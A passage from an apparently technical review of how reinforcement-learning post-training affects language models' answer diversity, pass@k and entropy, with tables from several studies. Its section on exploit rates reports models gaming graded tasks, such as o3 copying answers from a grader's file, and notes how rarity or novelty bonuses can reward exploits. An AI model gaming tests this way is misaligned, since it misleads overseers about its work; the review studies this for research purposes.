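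### Training choices that lower entropy

How fast entropy falls also depends on details of the training. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, identify three that matter:

- **Reusing rollouts.** Their version of GRPO trained on each batch twice, so some updates used rollouts from an outdated policy. It lost nearly 90% of its entropy. RLOO, a similar method that they ran with fresh rollouts for every update, lost considerably less.
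- **Limiting the size of updates.** GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, here 20%. A token at 50% can therefore reach 60% before reinforcement stops, while one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28% and keeps the lower limit at 20%, and it preserved much more entropy.
- **Rounding.** To apply these limits, the software compares a token's old and new log-probabilities. Common training software rounds both to bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits.

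Rounding matters because the software then exponentiates the difference. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 average to zero, but exponentiating them gives factors of 1.105 and 0.905, which average slightly more than 1. The software therefore tends to overestimate the ratio of new to old probability. Tokens that are gaining probability reach the upper limit too early, and those losing it reach the lower limit too late. Petrenko and colleagues observed both effects.

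When they removed this rounding and trained in a more precise format, entropy rose rapidly in a DAPO run where it had previously collapsed. They suggest that some published cases of entropy collapse were numerical artifacts. A fall in entropy in one laboratory's software is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm causes it.

Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty of strength 0.001, which might seem an obvious safeguard for variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. A penalty this weak could be expected to do little, but the theory does not explain why it would lower pass@128.

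### Training that solves new problems

Other experiments have found gains at large k. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, describe two from 2025. *AceReason-Nemotron* reported statistically significant improvements in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems. *ProRL*, which trained for longer than usual, found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. It suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too early for much exploration, or had trained on too narrow a range of tasks. However, the longer GRPO run by Yue and colleagues lost more pass@k than their shorter one, so extra training steps are not enough by themselves.

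Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, changed what the model trained on. They repeated the following process three times:

1. Sample 256 answers to each problem to find out which ones the model solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Choose ten problems that it rarely solves and ten just beyond its reach, and fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to them.
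3. Run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, including some that the model has not yet solved.

Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5.

This shows that a model can learn to solve problems that its base model could not. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the stronger model supplied solutions that the trained model could not find. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at both small and large k. A few examples can also strongly affect later reinforcement learning, as *Countdown-Code* showed for exploits.

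### Real solutions or lucky guesses?

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, even one that follows from faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random on each attempt would have a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A language model can often do better by narrowing the range before it guesses. If training made a model guess less, pass@k could fall without any loss of correctly reasoned solutions.

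Wen and colleagues make this objection. They propose CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if a second language model approves the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@k up to 1,024 attempts. On Minerva, the trained model had no advantage under CoT-Pass@k.

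One theorem shows that GRPO on average reinforces correct reasoning, provided correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to reach the right answer. The theorem treats all correct reasoning on a problem as one group, so it does not rule out GRPO reinforcing a common correct method at the expense of a rare one.

CoT-Pass@k is only as reliable as its judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) introduced errors into 720 correct solutions and measured how often three judges still approved them. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as their judge.

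| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the reasoning changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges detected the altered number in the reasoning, and the original judge accepted most wrong answers. CoT-Pass@k therefore cannot show that a solution's reasoning is sound.

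However, requiring a judge's approval lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for older models, including the Qwen2.5 family that Wen and colleagues studied, but by only 4.1 points for newer models. The judges were therefore responding to something more common in the older models' correct answers, which may have been faulty reasoning or some other feature.

Yue and colleagues checked reasoning by hand on problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Among these problems in a school-level set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model's successes were mostly luck. The base models also overtook the trained ones on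 programming problems, where a guess is unlikely to pass a good set of tests.

The exact size of the loss therefore remains uncertain, especially at 1,024 attempts on AIME, but lucky guesses probably do not explain all of it.

### Losing intended solutions without an exploit

A model could stop solving its hardest problems even under a perfect test, and fixing a loophole would not bring back solutions lost this way. To tell whether an exploit caused a loss, researchers need a comparison run without the loophole, as Wu and Tang had, and a measure of success over many attempts in both runs.

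Pass@k can also miss the loss of an intended solution, because it does not measure how many different methods a model uses on a problem. Detecting that loss requires counting distinct correct answers, as d'Aliberti and colleagues did.

Rare strategies that add little to accuracy now may be useful in later training. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on tasks that involve operating apps, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO in the first stage did poorly in the second, while those that had kept more entropy continued to explore.

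Losing rare solutions might also make a later exploit more dangerous. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a correct answer that can compete with an exploit. If the success rate falls to 0.01%, only about 0.16% of groups contain one, so any exploit that appears will usually be the only response to earn a reward. This remains a prediction because none of these experiments included a loophole. Researchers could test it by adding a loophole after different amounts of training with an accurate reward.

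## Measurements of released language models

Training experiments usually change one thing at a time, whereas a released model has gone through several kinds of training in succession. Comparing the model's saved versions can show at which stage variety disappeared.

An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024), linked the loss of variety to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the study found that this training made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Later studies have examined the stages of training separately, checked how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and compared models from different companies.

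### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of the Olmo 3 models, all with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 descend from it by three routes:

- The Think models reason at length before answering. Their developers first used supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models. Preference training (DPO) then taught the model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO came last.
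- The Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning examples come from more sources. Their training starts from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model.
- The six RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. Reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

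Each checkpoint answered each prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, code and questions about contested values. The main measure of diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of final answers, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

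| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The −38% for Instruct is a net figure. Its fine-tuning began from a model that had already lost 62%, so it restored 24 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data probably explain the recovery, but they acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may by itself restore some variety.

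After all three stages of either route, 16 answers had about as much variety as 1.8 completely different answers, compared with 3.4 for the base model.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives?

Part of this loss is only a loss of wrong answers. To separate it out, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance among all answers and again among correct ones on six tasks with automatic checks. If both fall by the same amount, the model has lost alternatives as well as mistakes. These are the figures for three of the tasks, where IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MBPP consists of short Python problems and GSM8K of school mathematics:

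| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Think | Correct answers, base | Correct answers, Think | Drop among correct answers as a share of the total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.333 | 0.187 | 95% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.196 | 0.064 | 65% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 70% |

The last column follows from the other four, but the study's text gives different shares, 83.4% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. IFEval lost mostly alternatives by either set of figures. For MBPP, the loss was mainly of alternatives according to the table, but mainly of mistakes according to the text. In a separate comparison of program structure, the average difference between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 to 0.59, which suggests that the loss of alternatives was substantial.

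The two models' correct-answer averages also cover partly different problems, which weakens the comparison. A problem counts towards a model's average only if that model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model solves about 24% of MBPP problems on the first attempt, while the Think model solves 44%.

Different measures of diversity can give opposite results. On a story-writing task, the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Think's stories were more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. A language-model judge preferred them to the base model's stories in over 97% of comparisons.

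### What this says about reinforcement learning

In both three-stage routes, the model lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning is therefore probably not the main cause of the finished models' lack of variety, but this does not show that it is harmless.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, removed little diversity partly because little remained. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's diversity was already at its lowest level, which left room for reinforcement learning to broaden it slightly. The effect also varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's diversity by 37% of the base model's level, and this task accounts for more than half of the 5% average loss.

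The RL-Zero models started with all of the base model's variety, but most learned little. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that has barely changed will keep its variety. One exception, a version trained longer on code, went from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval. Its correct programs were less varied than the base model's in meaning (0.071 against 0.123) but about equally varied in structure (0.58 against 0.59).

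Reinforcement learning may also have narrowed the range of Olmo 3's answers indirectly. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that supplied Think's training examples, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If that training had narrowed DeepSeek-R1's answers, Think would have learned the narrower range by imitation, and the loss of diversity would appear at the supervised fine-tuning stage.

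Other evidence shows losses during reinforcement learning itself. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that diversity of both meaning and style fell steadily over training, and Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall when they trained a base model directly. The Olmo 3 results are consistent with the earlier finding by Kirk and colleagues that reinforcement learning can reduce variety, but they show that other stages can remove more of it first.

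The effect of the data is also uncertain, because Think and Instruct differ in their examples, their starting points and whether they reason before answering. Isolating the effect of the examples would require training the same model twice with only the examples changed.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether a user who gets too little variety from one model could get more by trying several. They collected open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a motto for a social media page. For 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models. The main results cover 25 of the models.

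When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where identical answers score 1. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

Two answers to the same request share a topic and format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. Comparing these numbers with the 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different requests therefore overstates how much the models repeat ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lowest averages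 between models, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat ideas.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A plot of the answers appeared to show two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original answers, and found that 90.2% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were spread over many rare comparisons. One dominant comparison is a clearer case of mode collapse than two groups would be. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested with newer models.

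People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither study includes human responses for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Artificial Hivemind* also does not compare models before and after training, so its results cannot show that optimization made the models similar. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

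### Missing or only harder to reach?

A model that never gives a particular answer by default may still be able to give it on request. Repeated sampling with a neutral prompt cannot show whether the model has lost that ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling imagery, or for something other than what most language models would write, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a significant change, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

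Karouzos and colleagues turned off reasoning in the Olmo 3 Think models to test whether it was limiting the variety of their answers. They conclude that variety did not return, so the loss must lie in what the models had learned. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where the final model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating human-written ones in 12.5% of comparisons instead of 38.2%, so some of the recovered variety may have come from poor writing.

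In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) directly tested whether training removes the ability to give an alternative answer. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable responses, such as one favouring individual choice and the other favouring the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to prefer one side, with a separate run for each side of six cultural values.

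The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly asked for it. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. A weaker KL penalty made this decline worse, as one would expect from the formula for the KL-regularized optimum. The models kept the ability longer when they answered in their own words, but it eventually declined then too.

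In most failures, the model could no longer identify which response matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained Llama models that had almost completely lost this ability to match responses to views. After a few updates, the models could both identify and follow the requested view on over 90% of new questions, while largely keeping their trained default. The prompts for this training resembled the test prompts, which may have helped. Still, the fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the ability without erasing it.

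These training runs were deliberately one-sided, so they do not measure how much steerability released models have lost. They do show that defaulting to a narrow range of behaviour is a separate problem from being unable to behave otherwise, and can appear well before it.

### Exploit rates in released models

Other studies count exploits in released models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as searching logs, training a small predictor and speeding up code. The models could run commands and read or write files, and the prompt did not mention exploits. The tasks had both legitimate solutions and shortcuts. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log, but instead copied the answers from a file meant for the grader.

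Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mainly supervised fine-tuning, used exploits 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the base model, used them 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%).

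The gap is too large to be chance, but the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also lacks V3's supervised fine-tuning, which may teach a model to do tasks as instructed. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as observational. The breakdown by task type is less reliable than the total. V3's reported rates of 0.4% to 0.8% cannot come from 10 runs of six steps per type, because one exploit in 60 steps would give 1.7%.

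Models from other companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's exploit rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, a reasoning model. But the two Claude models with no detected exploits were also trained with reinforcement learning, so this training does not always produce a high exploit rate.

All 13 models used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The harder versions had the same shortcuts, but a legitimate solution typically took 23 commands instead of 12. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also found that exploits were generally more common on harder tasks. These results agree with the training experiments, in which exploits spread sooner when legitimate work earned less reward.

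Exploit rates also depend on the test environment, so the same model can look safe in one test and unsafe in another. In Thaman's tests, measures such as hiding the grader's files and checking each step reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%.

These rates don't show that exploits replaced intended solutions, because Thaman scored correctness and exploits separately, and a run could count as both correct and an exploit. R1-Zero had far more exploits than V3 but also produced correct results on slightly more tasks (81.2% versus 77.8%).

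### Measuring variety and exploits together

Nobody seems to have measured both variety and exploits in the same released models. The studies above share few models, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 appear in both *Artificial Hivemind* and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, possibly in different versions. The two models' answers to open-ended requests had an average similarity of 0.81, among the highest of any pair, and both models had exploit rates below 1%. Models can evidently give similar answers to creative requests without frequently using exploits, but two models are too few to establish a general relationship.

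The closest study is *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which measured entropy and reward hacking in the same checkpoints, although it trained them for the experiment instead of using released models. It trained models on preferences with three strengths of penalty for diverging from the starting model, then applied reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward on GSM8K. The strongest penalty produced the lowest entropy and the most reward hacking. To explain this, the paper proposes that a low-entropy model writes unusual answers that the reward model cannot judge reliably.

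This is weak evidence that low variety causes exploits, because it comes from three settings that differ in more than entropy. The mathematical argument is also inconsistent. Its intended conclusion is that entropy cannot rise as the penalty gets stronger, but the property used to prove this implies that entropy cannot fall.

Olmo 3 would be a good subject for a better test, because its checkpoints from every stage are public. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same programming tasks, with and without a loophole, and count exploits and distinct correct methods. They would need to make more than 16 attempts per task to catch rare methods, and to try several sampling temperatures. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0, and found that the lower setting reduced the base model's diversity by about 11%. Thaman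 used 0.7 for most models but the provider's own settings for OpenAI's reasoning models, so differences in sampling could account for part of the gap between those groups.

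## Trials of training methods that preserve diversity

Most methods for keeping a language model's answers varied change one part of the GRPO step. KL penalties and entropy bonuses add a term to the training objective. Rarity and novelty bonuses change the reward for each rollout, and distribution matching sets a target for how to divide probability among the rollouts in a group. The fairest trials compare the same model trained on the same problems with and without the change, but most of these measure pass@k or solution quality, not the number of distinct correct methods.

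### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards variety among wrong answers as well as right ones. The price depends on the bonus's strength, α, and on how many correct answers exist. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and nothing else restrains the policy, the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). With 10,000 possible wrong answers, the accuracy at the optimum is:

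| Correct answers available | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 13% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 60% |

Doubling the strength ruins the policy when correct answers are few and does less damage when they are plentiful.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in training. They added an entropy bonus to GRPO on four tasks and had GPT-5 estimate the number of ways to solve each of 200 problems per task. The tasks included Countdown, the arithmetic game that Khalifa and colleagues used, and Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying.

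| Task | Estimated solutions per problem | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8, with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | 47.1% | 38.1% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Countdown, three numbers | 6.5 | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Countdown, three or four numbers | 15.7 | 73.4% | 76.8% |

The bonus did worse than plain GRPO on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, even at the best of four strengths. An entropy penalty, which rewards the model for concentrating probability on fewer outputs, had the opposite effects, helping on MATH500 and hurting on Countdown. The number of solutions is a plausible explanation for the difference between tasks, but the four tasks also differ in other ways, including which model Gai and colleagues trained on each.

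Entropy bonuses can also make training unstable. In small pilot runs for *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) found that an entropy bonus did as well as the novelty bonus they chose for their larger experiment, but was less stable. Variants that added entropy to the advantage did worse than the baseline. The researchers used these pilots only to select a method, not as a full comparison.

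Instead of using a fixed strength, Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods that adjust it during training to steer entropy towards a target. REPO changes the advantages, and ADAPO changes the limits on each update. These methods gave the best results among runs that reused rollouts, about as good as training on fresh ones. Accuracy depended on entropy over the whole run, and runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well. However, correcting rounding errors in the training software was enough by itself to reach 79% and 71% on the two test sets of AppWorld, a collection of tasks that involve operating apps. If a diversity method is tested on uncorrected software, its apparent benefit might therefore come from compensating for these errors.

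There is less matched evidence on KL penalties, apart from the trial by Yue and colleagues in which a weak penalty lowered pass@128. Gai and colleagues used no KL penalty in their mathematics runs with Qwen models. On Countdown, they varied the penalty's strength and their own method still beat GRPO by about 3.2% on average, so adjusting the penalty does not seem to replace the other methods.

### Paying more for rare answers

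Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, divides each rollout's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose that six of eight rollouts give answer A, two give answer B, and both answers are correct:

| | Answer A (six rollouts) | Answer B (two rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage under GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the group | 0.75 | 0.25 |
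| Scaled reward | 1.33 | 4 |
| Advantage after scaling | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The scaled rewards have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.15, which gives the last row. The model would learn nothing from this group under plain GRPO. With scaling, training makes A less likely and B more likely until the two are equally common. Every scaled reward is then 2, and the advantages return to zero.

The calculation is the same if B is an exploit. If seven rollouts are correct and the eighth is an exploit that passes, each correct rollout gets a scaled reward of 1.14 and an advantage of −0.38, while the exploit gets a scaled reward of 8 and an advantage of +2.65. Training would push the model away from the correct answer and towards the exploit, whereas plain GRPO would give both an advantage of zero. Scaling would also stop the exploit from completely replacing the correct answer, because the exploit's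 reward shrinks as it becomes more common.

Sinha and colleagues limit the scaling by treating any share below a minimum as equal to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.2, the exploit's scaled reward falls from 8 to 5, but its advantage is still +2.65, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between rewards whenever a group contains only two different ones. Sinha and colleagues also warn that preserving diversity can preserve undesirable answers if the reward accepts them.

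Their main test uses HypoSpace, a set of problems for which the full list of valid answers is known. The measure is the percentage of those answers that a trained model finds, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in variety. In a drug discovery test, scaling also raised the number of distinct molecules above a high reward threshold from 418 to 1,580, using the same 10,000 evaluations as an established method. But the HypoSpace measure counts the valid answers found, not the fraction of attempts that are valid, so it would not show a loss of accuracy.

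The results also depend on the settings. On causal graphs, groups of 4 rollouts found 17.6% of the valid answers, hardly more than GRPO. Groups of 32 found between 25.6% and 35.3%, depending on the minimum share. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from the 15 combinations of settings Sinha and colleagues tried.

The method also needs outcomes that repeat. If eight correct programs all have different text and nobody groups them by approach, each has a share of one eighth, so the scaling has no effect.

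Another approach ranks a group's rollouts by how likely the model was to produce them, and gives the likelier correct answers less reward. This needs no rule for grouping answers, but it was fragile when Gai and colleagues tested six penalty strengths on Countdown. The weakest penalty, which reduced a correct answer's reward by at most 5%, worked best. With penalties that could reduce the reward by 15% or more, training collapsed and accuracy fell to zero.

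### Treating correct and incorrect answers differently

Variety among wrong answers is of no use to anyone. Differential smoothing, the method that Gai and colleagues developed, encourages variety only among correct answers. It changes each rollout's advantage A after GRPO has standardized the rewards:

- correct answers: A − γ_p log π(y)
- incorrect answers: A + γ_n log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gave to response y, and γ_p and γ_n set the strength of each change. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so correct answers gain and incorrect ones lose. Suppose two responses have log-probabilities of −60 and −100, and both strengths are 0.01, as in some of the mathematics runs. If both are correct, the likelier one gains 0.6 and the rarer one gains 1.0. If both are incorrect, they lose the same amounts, so the model's mistakes become more alike.

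In an idealized version of this training with no KL penalty, the optimum makes all correct answers equally likely. If the penalty is as strong as the smoothing, a correct answer that was four times as likely as another under the reference model is twice as likely at the optimum.

Gai and colleagues prove that, for any entropy bonus, some setting of differential smoothing is at least as accurate and keeps the model at least as close to the base model. They also claim greater diversity, but they prove an advantage only in accuracy. The inequality they print for diversity is reversed, and the settings used in their proof give both methods the same spread over correct answers.

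In trials with several models on five sets of mathematics problems, the method raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. Each half of the method alone also beat GRPO. The change for correct answers helped most when models had many attempts, while the change for incorrect answers helped at every number of attempts. Some of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger signal against mistakes rather than from diversity.

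Gai and colleagues also compared trained models with their base model, in percentage points of pass@k:

| Attempts | GRPO minus base | Differential smoothing minus base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO eventually falls behind the base model, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, while the smoothed model stays slightly ahead of the base model. This suggests that smoothing kept some rare solutions that GRPO lost. However, GRPO does slightly better than the smoothed model at 64 attempts.

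The method does not require a definition of when two answers are the same. However, longer responses usually have lower probabilities, so a correct answer could earn a larger bonus just by being longer. A rare exploit that passes the check would also receive the bonus, because it counts as correct.

### Matching a target distribution

Another family of methods specifies how probable each answer should be and trains the model to match. FlowRL, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), aims for probabilities that increase exponentially with reward. To turn rewards into probabilities, it must learn a normalizing constant for the target distribution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, avoid this in their method, DMPO, by matching probabilities only within each group of rollouts:

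1. Give each rollout a target share proportional to exp(reward/α).
2. Calculate the model's share for each rollout from its average log-probability per token, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage.
3. Add the average squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

In the group with six As and two Bs, all eight rollouts have the same reward, so each has a target of 0.125. If the model's typical token probability is 0.8 in the As and 0.6 in the Bs, its shares are 0.133 for each A and 0.100 for each B. Each B's share is below its target, so DMPO makes the B responses somewhat more likely. But A still has six of the eight targets, or 75% of the total, so DMPO, unlike inverse probability scaling, does not cancel A's higher frequency. DMPO also cannot preserve an answer that is missing from the group.

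Li and colleagues tested DMPO on ten hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. Their quality ratio compares a model's solution with that of a standard algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO raised this ratio from 40.1% to 43.9% for problems given as text and from 38.4% to 43.1% for those given as images. It also raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 42.5% to 44.5%.

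These scores measure quality. Li and colleagues infer from them that the model explored more, but entropy was lower under DMPO than under GRPO. The gain also depended on details of the method. On the image problems, the matching term without GRPO scored 38.5%, and a version that used another measure of the difference between the shares scored 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO in each case.

DMPO's target gives weight to several answers, while GRPO's implicit target gives weight only to answers with the highest reward. Li and colleagues attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence that GRPO implicitly minimizes, but the difference in targets is probably more important, because both directions have the same optimum if a policy can represent the target exactly.

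In their 2025 paper on KL penalties, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues propose changing the reward to make the target distribution more even. Among answers above a quality threshold, those less likely under the reference model get a higher reward, by exactly enough to make all of them equally likely at the KL-regularized optimum. If the reference model makes answer A four times as likely as answer B and the penalty's strength is 0.1, B needs an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. This offsets the reference model's bias toward some answers, but it would also raise the reward for an unlikely exploit above the threshold.

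### Bonuses for novelty

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVER, a method that rewards differences between whole responses. It uses two measures of difference. One compares the wording of each response with that of the others in its group. The other is the fraction of a response's formulas that appear in no other response, so a solution with two unique formulas out of five scores 0.4.

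Hu and colleagues expected models to exploit this bonus, since being different is easier than being correct, so they capped it, reduced its weight as training went on and gave it only to correct responses. When they instead gave it to all responses or only to incorrect ones, responses grew very long and accuracy on test problems dropped sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

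This experiment shows that restricting the bonus to correct answers is essential. Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that the bonus cannot change which policies are optimal. That would require the bonus to cancel out over a complete response, but their own derivation leaves a reward equal to the finished response's diversity. Restricting the bonus to correct answers protects accuracy because the bonus is never negative, so a correct response always receives more reward than an incorrect one.

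The other two safeguards are incomplete. When every response in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the bonuses, and GRPO scales that difference up to full size even if the bonus has a very small weight. A model can also still game the measure with correct responses. For example, adding five irrelevant formulas to the solution above would raise its score from 0.4 to 0.7.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DIVER averaged 43.1% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 40.7% when trained with a version of GRPO that already included DAPO's higher limit on probability increases. On three tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 55.2% with GRPO to 58.8% with DIVER. With 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2025, DIVER reached 50.0%, 6.7 points above the next-best method, a difference of two problems out of 30.

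Maniparambil and colleagues measured a response's novelty against a fixed reference, the model before reinforcement learning, instead of against the rest of its group. In two runs, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model only on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. Both runs used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates for each response instead of each token. One run also added a bonus for correct responses that were unlikely under the reference model, judging by their 100 least likely tokens. The bonus could change the reward by at most 0.2 in either direction.

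| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | GSPO | GSPO with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | 23.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% |
| Bridges puzzles | 28.0% | 79.5% | 46.0% |
| Pattern puzzles | 34.3% | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| Undead puzzles | 22.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Galaxies puzzles | 45.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

The bonus improved pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult mathematics problems, but lowered the average score on the training puzzles from 64% to 57%. Most of that drop came from Bridges.

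The gain in mathematics is uncertain. Twenty problems were solved by both trained models, 16 by the novelty model only and 9 by the other model only. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The novelty results also come from the checkpoint that did best on mathematics, which probably inflates them.

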